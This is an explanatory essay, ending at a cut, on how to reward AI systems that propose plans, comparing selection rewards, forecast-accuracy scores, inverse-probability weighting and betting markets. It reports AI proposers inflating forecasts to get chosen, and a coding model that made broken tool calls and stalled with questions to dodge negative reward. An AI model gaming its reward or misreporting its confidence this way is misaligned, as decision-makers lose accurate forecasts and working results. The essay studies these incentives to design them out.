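# Rewarding AI Proposers for Realized Outcomes Rather Than for Being Selected

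## What an AI proposer is paid for

A proposer is an AI system or person that submits a plan for someone else to accept or reject. Programmers already work with AI proposers, and some AI safety researchers want to use them for much larger jobs, such as building a factory or developing a drug. Several systems would each draft a plan, a person or committee would approve one, and another system would carry it out. The person or committee is the decision-maker, which economists call "the principal", and bears the consequences of the plan.

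The simplest reward for a proposer is a selection reward, which it earns when the decision-maker picks its plan. A proposer can then do well by making its plan sound better than it is. An outcome reward, which depends on what happened after someone carried out the plan, seems to solve this problem, but only the chosen plan has an outcome because the decision-maker doesn't carry out the others.

### Several plans, one approval

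The code editor Cursor offers a small version of this setting. According to its version 2.0 release notes, *New Coding Model and Agent Interface*, a programmer can have parallel agents write several plans to review, and can create a plan with one model and build it with another.

As a proposal for organizing powerful AI, the arrangement draws a good deal on the "open agency" model that Eric Drexler set out in an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. In this model, generative models (systems that produce text or other output in response to a prompt) draft many different plans, separate critics help to select among them, and agents with bounded tasks, budgets and schedules carry out the chosen plan step by step. Drexler was arguing against a picture in which a single agent holds a goal, plans in private and acts on its own plan. He is describing roles, and a very capable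 model could fill any of them, so the proposer may know far more than the person reading its plan.

Drexler says little about how to train the proposers. He regards a pure language model as something that generates plans on request, without goals of its own. Only in a note does he remark that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its output, might fit models to their roles. This kind of training can reward a proposer for having its plans selected. He also observes that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. That is a sensible filter, but rewarding a proposer for passing it rewards good explanation, whatever the quality of the plan.

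Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, describes a more commercial case. A customer wants to migrate a production computer system, and rival providers on a marketplace for AI agents each submit a plan, claims about their skills and forecasts of whether the plan will work. The customer then decides, and somebody later evaluates the providers' advice and pays for it. One call to a language model could do the advising, deciding and evaluating. Della Penna objects that a provider's report should influence the decision but not the later verdict on that provider.

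### Selection, accuracy, result

Suppose two proposers each submit a plan to a decision-maker who has money to run only one. Plan A would succeed with probability 0.6 and plan B with probability 0.4. Success is worth 1 to the decision-maker and failure is worth 0. Each proposer knows its own plan's chance of success, which is a generous assumption but simplifies the arithmetic. The decision-maker doesn't know these probabilities and runs the plan whose proposer forecasts the higher chance of success. If both proposers report honestly, the decision-maker runs A and gets 0.6 on average.

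Under a selection reward, each proposer gets 1 if the decision-maker picks its plan and 0 if not. B's proposer loses with an honest forecast of 0.4. If it claims 0.7, it wins, and its reward doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. The decision-maker ends up with 0.4 on average. A's proposer has the same reason to inflate and can answer 0.7 with 0.8. If this continues, both forecasts end up near 1 and carry no information. Craig Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) makes the general point that an expert who cares which decision follows has a clear incentive to misreport unless a scoring rule holds the expert accountable for the forecast. A selection reward gives proposers that kind of stake in the decision. How much harm it does depends on how well the decision-maker can judge a plan by reading it.

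A reward can instead depend on the accuracy of a prediction. The proposer attaches a forecast to its plan and earns more the closer the forecast comes to what happened. This directly discourages the inflated 0.7, but it gives the proposer no reason to draft good plans, because an honest forecast of a mediocre plan can earn as much as an honest forecast of an excellent one. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) starts from another problem with this reward: an agent that maximizes predictive accuracy has an incentive to steer its principal towards actions whose results are easy to predict.

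The reward can instead depend on the result, so that a proposer earns 1 if its plan runs and succeeds. A better plan then earns more. But unless B's proposer has to put something at risk to take part, it still benefits from inflating its claim, because it earns 0.4 on average if selected and 0 if rejected. Hudson notes that paying an expert in proportion to the decision-maker's gain requires the decision-maker to specify what counts as a gain, and how much, which is often hard. It is easy in the example only because success is assumed to be worth 1.

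Accuracy rewards and result rewards are both outcome rewards, since both wait for the plan to run.

### What payment means for an AI system

The "payment" for an AI system is usually a training signal, a number that developers assign to an output and that a training algorithm uses to make similar outputs more or less frequent. Unlike a human consultant who gets a fee, the system receives nothing, and it need not want the number in any ordinary sense.

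*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a plain account of the rewards behind Cursor's autocomplete feature, which suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The training algorithm lets the model vary its behavior and reinforces the actions that earn a high reward. In the post's example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25 on average. The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion when its chance of acceptance exceeds 25% and showing nothing otherwise. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, but it worked as intended. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

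Rewarding an autocomplete model when a programmer accepts its suggestion is a pure selection reward. This seems fairly harmless, because the programmer sees the entire suggestion before accepting it. Someone who approves a plan, however, sees only a description of things that haven't happened yet.

Saying that a proposer "gains" by a claim therefore means that training favors such claims. Hudson lists several ways the incentive can arise even if developers don't intend to train for it. The model may search over possible predictions and pick the one with the best expected score. Selection among models, or commercial competition between them, can have the same effect as training. A model trained only on historical data may also behave differently once it can influence what happens.

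An AI proposer is sometimes paid in money or further work. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes a test market in which 25 AI agents hire one another for tasks such as data analysis and document editing. Agents bid with a price and a written proposal, and the hiring agent chooses on price, reputation and approach. The winner is guaranteed half of its bid, and the hiring agent decides on the other half after inspecting the work, without seeing its true benchmark score. The guaranteed half is close to a reward for being selected, while the other half depends on the hiring agent's judgment of the work, which may differ from its actual quality. Every six rounds, the market removes the poorest agent and copies the wealthiest, including its model and skills. Models and skills that earn money therefore become more common, roughly as rewarded behavior does in training.

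### Scoring a forecast

An obvious formula for rewarding accuracy can give a proposer a reason to misreport its forecast. Suppose a proposer earns its forecast probability of success if the plan succeeds and one minus that forecast if the plan fails. Plan B has a 0.4 chance of success, so a forecast *q* earns 0.4*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) on average. This is highest at *q* = 0, so a proposer that believes the chance is 0.4 does best by forecasting certain failure.

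A proper scoring rule avoids this. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, define it through a game in which a forecaster quotes a probability distribution, nature reveals the result, and the forecaster pays a penalty that depends on both. The rule is proper if quoting one's true belief makes the expected penalty as small as it can be, and strictly proper if only the true belief does so. The idea had early applications in weather forecasting, and the standard example is the penalty named after Glenn Brier, the squared distance between forecast and result. Turned into a reward, it gives the quadratic score:

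score = 1 − (forecast − result)², where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Suppose the decision-maker runs plan B whatever its proposer claims. The average score weights success by 0.4 and failure by 0.6.

| Forecast for plan B | Score if B succeeds | Score if B fails | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 (honest) | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
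| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

Claiming 0.7 lowers the average score by 0.09. In general, if the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the average score is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*p* − *q*)². When the plan is fixed, the forecaster controls only the last term, which is the penalty for misreporting, here (0.4 − 0.7)² = 0.09. An honest forecast for plan A would also score 0.76 on average.

The expected loss in score is the square of the exaggeration, so small exaggerations lower the score very little. Forecasting 0.5 instead of 0.4 lowers it by only 0.01 on average. The 0.09 loss from forecasting 0.7 is also an average. Plan B succeeds four times in ten, and when it does, the inflated forecast scores 0.91 while the honest one scores 0.64. It would take about forty scored plans like B before the gap between the two averages reached twice its standard error.

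The guarantee also assumes that the forecaster cares only about its average score. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) notes that a rule that is proper for a risk-neutral agent, such as the quadratic score, may not be proper for a risk-averse one. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes expected reward, so using the score as a training signal comes close to the risk-neutral case. An agent with a bank balance in a market that deletes the poorest agents might not be risk-neutral.

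Developers already train forecasting models this way. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used proper scores to reward the language model Qwen3-32B once the events it had forecast were resolved. Its Brier score improved by 27%, and its calibration error (the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies) fell by half. *FutureWorld* (2026) used the negative Brier penalty, −(forecast − result)², as the reward on live questions, and accuracy generally rose over eight consecutive days of training. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a model on a single realized outcome can teach it to rationalize what happened instead of estimating how likely it was.

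These results are encouraging about accuracy rewards in general, but they come from questions that resolve regardless of the model's forecast. A proposer's forecast helps determine which plan is carried out and so produces a result.

### The plan that nobody ran

The decision-maker described earlier runs the plan with the higher forecast. If B's proposer reports 0.4, the decision-maker runs A, and the 0.4 is never tested. If it reports 0.7, the decision-maker runs B, and the proposer's score averages 0.67. The incentive to inflate therefore no longer depends on the 0.09 penalty, but on how 0.67 compares with the score the rule gives a proposer whose plan is not run. If that score is zero, the proposer does much better by inflating its forecast.

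The leading 1 in the quadratic score doesn't affect incentives when every plan runs, but it does when shelved plans score 0. Without it, no score can be above 0. A's proposer would average −0.24 with an honest forecast, so it does better by talking its plan down until the decision-maker picks the other one.

Cursor had a similar problem when training Composer, its coding model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls to outside tools. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those calls never brought a negative reward. Later it put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward did not punish code it hadn't written. Nobody was choosing between rival plans, so the case is only a parallel, but training did shift the model toward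 behavior that the reward didn't score. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting broken calls as failures. A decision-maker can't count rejected plans as failures, because a rejected plan may have been the better one.

Chen, Kash and colleagues point out in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that once someone chooses an action, only the predictions for that action can be checked, because the other actions are never taken. For a single forecaster and a decision-maker who always takes the best-looking plan, there is a proof that no scoring rule which treats all outcomes alike can ensure the forecaster has an incentive to predict honestly.

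Plans that aren't run produce no results to score, and there are five positions on how to deal with this. The first keeps the scoring rule for predictions but changes the choice so that every plan has some chance of running. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, works out which combinations of scoring and choosing keep experts honest. The second, from the economist Robin Hanson, is to give each plan its own betting market, use the prices to guide the decision, and cancel bets on plans that aren't run. The third is to give or sell the proposer a share in the result, so that it gains when the decision-maker does. The fourth is to have an overseer reward a plan for how good it looks beforehand, which makes everything depend on the overseer's judgment. The fifth is to design the scoring so that a proposer can't influence its own score.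 Hudson, for example, rewards each of several forecasters only for predicting better than the others, so none of them gains by influencing the decision.

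## Scoring predictions of what each plan would do

A decision-maker could ask for a forecast of what every plan would do, choose a plan based on the forecasts, and score the forecasts once the results come in. The case for this is strong. A proposer can't raise its score by impressing the reader, because nobody's opinion of a plan affects the score. The decision-maker also doesn't have to turn its values into a formula. It can ask what a factory would cost, how many people it would employ and how likely a serious accident is, and then weigh the answers itself. Developers can also train models on such scores, as Turtel and colleagues did.

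The method extends to several forecasters. In a scheme that Hanson devised for prediction markets, forecasters take turns revising a shared forecast, and each earns the score of its own version minus the score of the version before it. A forecaster who leaves the forecast unchanged earns nothing, and one who makes it worse loses on average. Because a forecaster can't change the previous version, subtracting that version's score doesn't affect which new forecast is best. A forecaster who considers only its current forecast therefore does best by being honest, as long as the forecasts don't affect the event.

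### A lie about wind power

Chen and colleagues show how this fails when the forecasts determine a decision. A company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The shared forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to report agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. As Hanson originally suggested for such markets, the company scores the forecasts for the investment it makes and cancels the others.

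If the expert reports honestly, the forecast for wind is 2/5 and the forecast for solar is 1/3, so the company invests in wind. The expert earns 0 because it left the wind forecast unchanged. Its correction to the solar forecast saved the company from a mistake, but the expert earns nothing for it because the company never invests in solar.

Now suppose the expert honestly reports its belief of 1/3 for solar but claims that wind has no chance. The company invests in solar. Chen and colleagues use a quadratic score, which equals 1 minus twice the squared error when there are two outcomes. The expert's forecast of 1/3 earns 5/9 on average and the earlier forecast of 2/3 earns 1/3, so the expert expects to earn 5/9 − 1/3 = 2/9. The company has a 1/3 chance of a profit when it could have had a 2/5 chance.

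Checking the expert's record wouldn't expose the lie, because its solar forecast was right and there was no result to compare with its wind forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a forecaster reports 0.25 for one action and 0.2 for another, leading the decision-maker to take the worse action. Everything the decision-maker can observe afterwards agrees with the forecast.

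### What Othman and Sandholm ruled out

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm had found the problem earlier, in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), and Chen and Kash restate their result in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (2011). One expert reports the chance that each of a finite list of plans will end well rather than badly. The decision-maker picks a plan by a deterministic rule, such as taking the highest forecast, and sees only that plan's result. If the expert is risk-neutral and cares about the choice only because it affects the score, no scoring rule makes the honest report the only one that maximizes the expert's expected score. This is because the expert can change its forecast for an unchosen plan without affecting its score, as long as the change doesn't cause that plan to be chosen.

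Othman and Sandholm found scoring rules that make a single expert honest about the chosen plan and also make it want the best plan to be chosen. One of them gives a score of 2*q* − *q*² after a success and −*q*² after a failure, where *q* is the forecast for the plan that ran. If that plan's true chance of success is *p*, an honest expert scores *p*² on average, so it prefers the plan with the highest *p*. The decision-maker gets the best plan and an accurate forecast for it, though the expert's forecasts for the other plans may be worthless.

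This fails when there are several forecasters. Othman and Sandholm proved that when forecasters revise a shared forecast in turn, no scoring rule makes honesty the best policy under "take the highest forecast". In their example, the shared forecast is 0.8 for plan A and 0.3 for plan B, and the last forecaster believes the true chances are 0.8 and 0.75. If it reports this, plan A runs and it earns 0. If it claims 0.81 for plan B, plan B runs and it is rewarded for correcting the 0.3. The formula above puts that reward at about 0.2 on average, although Chen and Kash print roughly 0.15. If plan B doesn't run, the forecaster still earns 0, the same as if it had been honest. A later forecaster with the same beliefs gains nothing by correcting the 0.81, so the shared forecast for plan B can stay there.

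Rival proposers who each forecast only their own plan are in something closer to an auction. In the running example, plans A and B have true chances of 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose the winner is rewarded by the same formula. If B's proposer wins with a forecast of *q*, it earns *q*(0.8 − *q*) on average. This is positive for any *q* below 0.8, so B's proposer has a reason to forecast above A's honest 0.6. A's proposer earns *q*(1.2 − *q*) on average, which is still positive above 0.8. If each can respond to the other's forecast, A wins with a forecast just above 0.8. The decision-maker runs the better plan but badly overestimates its chance of success.

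Chen and Kash considered ways to keep the choice deterministic. A forecaster has no reason to lie if it trusts the final shared forecast to be correct regardless of its own report, but the last forecasters know that nobody will correct them. The decision-maker could also occasionally pick a forecaster at random and pay it its whole score, without subtracting the previous forecast's score. That forecaster then has the same incentives as a single expert, but each such offer increases the decision-maker's possible losses.

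### Giving every plan a chance

Chen and colleagues solve the problem by changing both how the decision-maker chooses a plan and how it scores the forecasts. The decision-maker uses the forecasts to assign each plan a probability, then picks a plan at random using those probabilities. The favorite may get 95% or 99.9%, but every plan must have a probability above zero whatever the forecasts are, a property known as full support. When a plan runs, the decision-maker divides the forecaster's score by the probability that the plan had of being chosen, which statisticians call inverse-probability weighting.

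Let φ be the probability that the plan runs, and let *s* be the average score that a forecast would earn if the plan always ran. With probability φ the plan runs and the forecaster earns *s*/φ on average. Otherwise it earns 0. Its overall average is

φ × (*s*/φ) + (1 − φ) × 0 = *s*.

The φ cancels, even if the forecast helped to determine it. A more favorable forecast can make a plan more likely to be carried out, but the plan's score then counts for proportionally less. A forecaster who reports on several plans earns, on average, the sum of the ordinary scores it would get if the decision-maker carried out all of them. Chen and colleagues compare this with a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students have no reason to neglect a topic if any question might be graded and those less likely to be graded count for more.

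Randomizing the choice of plan isn't enough to keep forecasters honest without the right score. Chen and Kash give an example in which the decision-maker picks each plan with a probability proportional to its forecast, using a score that keeps a single expert honest. They then use the same score in a market where the current forecasts for two plans are 0.8 and 0.7, and the next forecaster knows that both are correct. That forecaster does best by reporting 0.75 for both plans, which removes the information that the decision-maker needs. This happens because each forecaster receives its own score minus the previous forecast's score. The subtracted score depends on which plan runs, so the forecaster can reduce it by influencing the choice. Chen and Kash left it open whether any randomized rule would work well in a market. Dividing an ordinary proper score by φ, the probability of choosing the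 plan that ran, solves the problem because no forecast's average score then depends on the choice.

Full support is necessary as well as sufficient. Suppose the final forecasts make it certain that the company won't invest in wind. Two experts who agree about solar but disagree about wind would then get the same average score from any given report, because wind's result never affects the score. The same report is therefore best for both, even though they can't both be reporting honestly if they make it. There are some exceptions when a single expert controls the final forecast, such as a plan with a forecast of exactly zero under the proportional rule, but Chen and colleagues doubt that they are useful in practice.

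The decision-maker can set each plan's probability of being chosen after reading the forecasts, then use those probabilities in scoring, provided the forecasters trust that every plan has some chance. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), on agents whose reported confidence affects how much autonomy they get, cites this combination as the way to restore honest reports. The approach assumes that forecasters care only about their scores, and *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (2026) notes that such mechanisms don't screen for a private stake in the decision.

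### What a 5% chance costs

Suppose the decision-maker in the running example runs the plan with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other plan 5% of the time. If both proposers are honest, B runs 5% of the time, and the decision-maker multiplies its proposer's score by twenty when it does. The honest forecast of 0.4 normally scores 0.64 if B succeeds and 0.84 if it fails. With the multiplier, it scores 12.8 in 2% of decisions, 16.8 in 3% and 0 in the other 95%. The average is 0.256 + 0.504 = 0.76, the same as if B always ran.

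If B's proposer claims 0.7, B becomes the favorite and runs 95% of the time. The decision-maker divides the score by 0.95, so the proposer's average score is 0.67. Inflating the forecast now lowers that average by 0.09 instead of raising it.

The drawback is that the decision-maker sometimes runs the worse plan, so it gets an average of 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.59 per decision instead of 0.60.

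The scores also become much noisier. If B always runs, the variance of its proposer's score is 0.0096. If B runs 5% of the time and its score is weighted by 20, the variance is about 11.2, more than a thousand times as large. Most of this comes from the leading 1 in the quadratic score, which becomes 20 when B runs and 0 when it doesn't. The decision-maker can remove this constant because it no longer affects incentives, since it adds the same amount on average whatever the forecast. Removing it cuts the variance to about 1.3. Subtracting B's average honest score, 0.76, instead of 1 cuts it to 0.19, which is the lowest any constant can achieve but still twenty times the original variance.

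A smaller chance of running B reduces the loss per decision but makes the scores even noisier. The table compares an honest prediction of 0.4 with an inflated prediction of 0.7 on the same series of decisions, with B run at random at the rate shown. The fourth column gives the number of decisions before the gap between the two average scores reaches twice its standard error.

| Chance that B runs | Weight on its score | Value lost per decision | Decisions needed | Total value lost |
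| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 0.1 | about 90 | about 9 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.01 | about 930 | about 9 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.002 | about 4,700 | about 9 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.0002 | about 47,000 | about 9 |

The total loss hardly changes, because it takes about 45 runs of B to tell the two forecasts apart and each run loses 0.2 on average. Running B less often spreads this loss over more decisions without reducing it. Training can reduce the problem, because a model that learns from thousands of different decisions doesn't need all 45 runs to come from the same plan. That doesn't help someone who approves one factory every ten years. The proposer's incentive is still correct on average, but its forecasts are almost never tested.

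### Simulated agents

In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), Wang and Pfeiffer tested whether learning agents respond to the weighted score. In a contextual bandit, a chooser repeatedly picks between options after getting some clues, and sees the result of only the chosen option. Here the options were two urns, each secretly either "red", with two-thirds red balls, or "blue", with one-third, and the decision-maker wanted to pick a red urn. Each agent privately drew a ball and revised a shared forecast for both urns. The decision-maker picked the urn with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other urn 10% of the time. Each agent's reward was its improvement on the previous forecast, divided by the probability of the decision-maker's choice.

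Groups of 3, 5, 9 or 15 agents, each holding one ball, learned to report accurately. Their final forecasts came very close to the correct probabilities, and they did about as well as a single agent that saw all the balls. Both the groups and the single agent picked fewer red urns than an ideal observer would have, which Wang and Pfeiffer attribute to the 10% of choices that went to the less promising urn.

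They also tried always picking the urn with the higher forecast. A single agent usually still learned to report honestly, but in some simulations it learned to understate its forecast for the other urn after drawing a red ball. With three agents, the first learned to overstate its forecasts for both urns and received most of the total score. The other two corrected the overstatements, and the final forecasts were about as accurate as under the 90/10 rule.

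This is weak evidence that the theoretical problem matters little in practice, because the agents were very simple, each adjusting a dozen weights in small steps. A small misreport that doesn't change the choice only lowers the score, so this kind of training has trouble finding the larger misreport that would benefit the agent. Wang and Pfeiffer make this point and suggest repeating the work with methods that search more widely. A language model that can work out the scoring rule might find the beneficial misreport directly.

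### Contracts that pay more for unlikely plans

When forecasters stake real money, a small φ creates large debts, because a forecaster who makes the shared forecast worse owes the difference in score divided by φ. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, let forecasters trade contracts instead. Each contract pays 1/φ dollars if a particular plan runs and has a particular result, and nothing otherwise.

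When plan B has a 5% chance of running, a contract on it pays $20 if B runs and succeeds. A trader who believes B would succeed 40% of the time values the contract at 0.05 × 0.4 × $20 = $0.40. An ordinary $1 contract on B's success would be worth the same if B were certain to run, so the price can still serve as a forecast. Wang and Pfeiffer prove that a payout of 1/φ, where φ is the plan's chance of running, gives traders the same average profit as the weighted scores. Traders get no refund if the plan doesn't run, unlike in Hanson's design.

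A trader who only buys contracts can't lose more than it paid for them. The market's creator bears the remaining risk, because it owes 1/φ dollars on every winning contract and can't know in advance how many contracts traders will buy, so no initial deposit is certain to cover the payouts. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take on this risk by selling bundles of contracts that don't affect the prices. The creator would then know its worst possible loss and could afford to give unpromising plans smaller chances of being chosen.

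A trader who buys the $0.40 contract still loses the whole stake 98 times in 100. In a market like Diagon, which regularly removes its poorest agent, an accurate forecaster could easily be removed before its first $20 payout. If the reward is only a training signal, no money is owed, and the weights add noise to training instead.

### Plans too dangerous to try

The main objection is that the decision-maker must sometimes carry out a plan that it expects to be disastrous. Chen and colleagues concede that this is "not ideal and possibly noncredible". If forecasters don't believe that the decision-maker would carry out such a plan, they won't expect their forecasts for bad plans to be tested, even if the decision rule nominally has full support.

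This matters little when a bad choice does little harm. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) used a decision market to choose which studies to replicate. Repeating an unpromising online experiment wastes some money and time but is unlikely to hurt anyone. Choosing Plan B would also do little harm, since it is only somewhat worse than A.

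Suppose instead that plan C has an even chance of causing an accident 100 times as bad as a success is good, so that it loses 50 on average. Running C 5% of the time would lose about 2.5 per decision, roughly four times what plan A is worth. To cut that loss to 0.01, the decision-maker would have to run C about once in 5,000 decisions and multiply its score by about 5,000. A training run with a thousand such decisions would most likely never test C. If it did, that one score could outweigh all the others, and the test could cause a real accident.

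The decision-maker can instead rule out dangerous plans first and randomize among the rest. Chen and Kash show that forecasters then keep a strict incentive to be honest about the remaining plans, but not about the excluded ones. Excluding plans like C seems clearly right. But someone has to recognize dangerous plans without relying on scored forecasts, so the method again depends on the decision-maker's own judgment. A good plan that looks dangerous never gets tested, and if only the remaining plans can earn a score, proposers have a reason to write plans that look safe.

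Screening on the forecasts themselves needs more care. Suppose the decision-maker drops every plan with a forecast below 0.2, and consider a plan whose true chance of success is 0.1. An honest proposer sees its plan dropped and earns 0. If it claims 0.2, the plan stays in and the forecast earns 0.90 on average under the weighted quadratic score. Chen and Kash's general theorem suggests a fix, which is to make the reward shrink to nothing at the cutoff. For example, the decision-maker could pay for how much a forecast beats a flat guess of 0.2:

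(result − 0.2)² − (result − forecast)², divided by φ.

An honest forecast of *p* above the cutoff now earns (*p* − 0.2)² on average. The proposer with the 0.1 plan earns 0 if it is honest and loses 0.03 on average if it claims 0.3. But the incentive becomes very weak near the cutoff. Below the cutoff, every forecast earns 0, so the decision-maker doesn't learn how bad the dropped plans are.

The same payment can make "take the highest forecast" safer when each proposer forecasts only its own plan. The decision-maker uses the rival's forecast as the cutoff and always runs the leading plan, so φ is 1 for the winner. If A's proposer reports 0.6 and B's proposer honestly expects 0.4 but claims 0.7, B's proposer loses 0.05 on average. Reporting 0.4 would have earned it 0, so it gains nothing by inflating. However, it could report 0.59 without loss, which would reduce the reward of A's proposer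 and mislead the decision-maker about how close the choice was.

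## Letting betting markets choose the plan

The weighted scores above reward only the forecasters whom the decision-maker invites. A betting market is open to anyone who thinks a forecast is wrong, including people who have no plan of their own. On April 25, 1996, Robin Hanson first posted his proposal to use such markets to guide decisions. As he recalls in *My Best Idea* (2026), he combined the older ideas that speculative markets pool information well and that information is mainly valuable when it informs a specific decision. The most useful markets would therefore estimate what would happen under each option in a decision. Hanson writes that this pitch usually drove away people who came to him about prediction markets, because they wanted to bet on topics in the news.

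### Vote on values, bet on beliefs

Futarchy is Hanson's proposal for using betting markets to choose government policy. In his short manifesto *Futarchy*, Hanson observes that nations often adopt policies that hurt almost everyone, even though some people understood the problem beforehand. Putting those experts in charge wouldn't help, because they might serve themselves and would soon stop being the relevant experts. He instead proposes that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and oversee its measurement afterwards, while speculators bet on how each policy would affect it. A proposal becomes law when the market clearly estimates that it would raise expected welfare. Hanson (2013), in *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, works through thirty-three design issues with the scheme.

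The proposal assumes that people can measure welfare after the fact and that markets forecast it well. Hanson thinks the measurement is manageable, because people can generally tell a rich, satisfied nation from a poor, miserable one. As evidence for the forecasting, Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, reports that the Iowa Electronic Markets, which cover US elections, beat major opinion polls in 451 of 591 comparisons. Markets inside Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official sales forecasts six times out of eight. However, none of these markets was used to decide the outcome it forecast.

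A committee member who believes an inflated claim usually loses nothing personally, but a trader who believes it buys at too high a price and loses money on average. Hanson expects non-experts who know they aren't experts to stay out, and the rest to "eventually lose their money, and then shut up". Money, and with it influence over prices, should gradually move to people who are hard to fool. A proposer also has to fool more people, because one skeptic with enough money can push a price back down, while a skeptic on a committee of nine has only one vote.

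### From deposit to settlement

Most of the recent trials come from decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs. Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, describes these as organizations that run largely on software, have no central management and usually make decisions by a vote of the people who hold their tokens. Few holders vote, and small holders have little reason to study a proposal. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* gives the example of a DAO deciding whether to cut the rewards it pays to users by 70%. Suppose its token sells for $1.00. The market then works as follows:

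1. A trader deposits $100 and receives 100 pass-dollars and 100 fail-dollars. The pass-dollars turn into real dollars if the proposal passes and become worthless if it fails. The fail-dollars do the opposite.
2. The DAO's tokens split in the same way. Traders buy and sell pass-tokens for pass-dollars in one market and fail-tokens for fail-dollars in another. Suppose pass-tokens cost $1.04 and fail-tokens cost $1.00. A trader who thinks the cut would raise the token's value to $1.10 spends all 100 pass-dollars on about 96 pass-tokens and keeps the fail-dollars.
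3. After some days or weeks, the software compares the average prices. The proposal passes if the pass price is at least 3% higher than the fail price.
4. If the proposal fails, the fail-dollars turn back into $100, as if someone had cancelled the bet. If it passes, the trader holds about 96 ordinary tokens, worth about $106 if the price reaches $1.10 and about $91 if it falls to $0.95.

In this design, the "result" is the price of the DAO's own token, which is available immediately. According to Strnad, the right decision for a DAO with economic aims is arguably the one that maximizes this price. A factory plan has no such token, so someone would have to measure the result and traders would have to wait for it.

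### Paying for improvements to the forecast

A market on an obscure plan may have nobody to trade with. Hanson's market scoring rule, which pays each forecaster for improving on the previous forecast, solves this with an automatic trader that always offers a price. Hanson prefers a logarithmic score, under which a trader who changes the price of success receives

*b* × ln(new price ÷ old price) if the plan succeeds,

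and the same formula applied to the price of failure if it fails. The sponsor chooses *b*, which sets the size of the stakes. The table uses *b* = $100 and a plan with a true 0.6 chance of success.

| Change in the price of success | Trader's result if the plan succeeds | Trader's result if it fails | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | +$18.23 | −$22.31 | +$2.01 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | +$28.77 | −$69.31 | −$10.46 |
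| 0.8 to 0.6 | −$28.77 | +$69.31 | +$10.46 |

The trader who inflates the price to 0.8 loses $10.46 on average, and the trader who corrects it gains the same amount, so the sponsor's net payment to the two is zero. The sponsor's total cost depends only on the opening and final prices, however many people trade in between, and can't exceed $69.31 if the market opens at 0.5.

Hanson also proves that the logarithmic rule is the only one under which a bet on event A given event B leaves the estimated chance of B unchanged. This is useful for decision markets, because a bet that a plan will succeed if it runs doesn't change the estimated chance that it will run.

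### What the proposer can earn

A proposer can trade on its own plan. If the market opens at 0.5 with *b* = $100, a proposer that knows its plan has a 0.9 chance of success earns about $37 on average by moving the price to 0.9, provided the plan runs. A proposer whose plan has a 0.6 chance earns about $2 by moving it to 0.6. Better plans therefore earn more, but the profit goes to whoever trades first, who may not be the proposer. If somebody else reads the plan and moves the price to 0.9, that trader gets the $37 and the proposer gets nothing. The proposer could also hold the DAO's token, which gives it a share in the result.

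Neither reward is a prize for being selected. But if the winning proposer also receives a grant or contract, it is still rewarded for being selected and can try to buy the decision.

In the running example, the prices settle at 0.6 for plan A and 0.4 for plan B. Suppose B's proposer buys until B's price is 0.61. If nobody responds, B runs and the proposer loses about $9 on its bets on average, so it profits overall whenever the prize is worth more than $9. If other traders push the price back down and A runs, the market cancels the bets on B and the proposer loses nothing.

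As in the example of solar and wind energy, traders who push the price back earn nothing if their correction stops a bad plan, because the market cancels their bets too. A skeptic who returns B's price to 0.4 saves the decision-maker from the worse plan but earns nothing. If the skeptic instead lowers the price only to 0.601, B still runs and the skeptic earns about 77 cents on average.

A larger *b* makes it more expensive for the proposer to buy the decision. For buying it to cost $1,000 on average, *b* would have to be about $11,000. If the market for the plan that runs opened at 0.5, the sponsor could then lose up to about $7,700 on it. Other traders might deter the proposer more cheaply, but they need a reason to bet.

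### Optimism's grants contest

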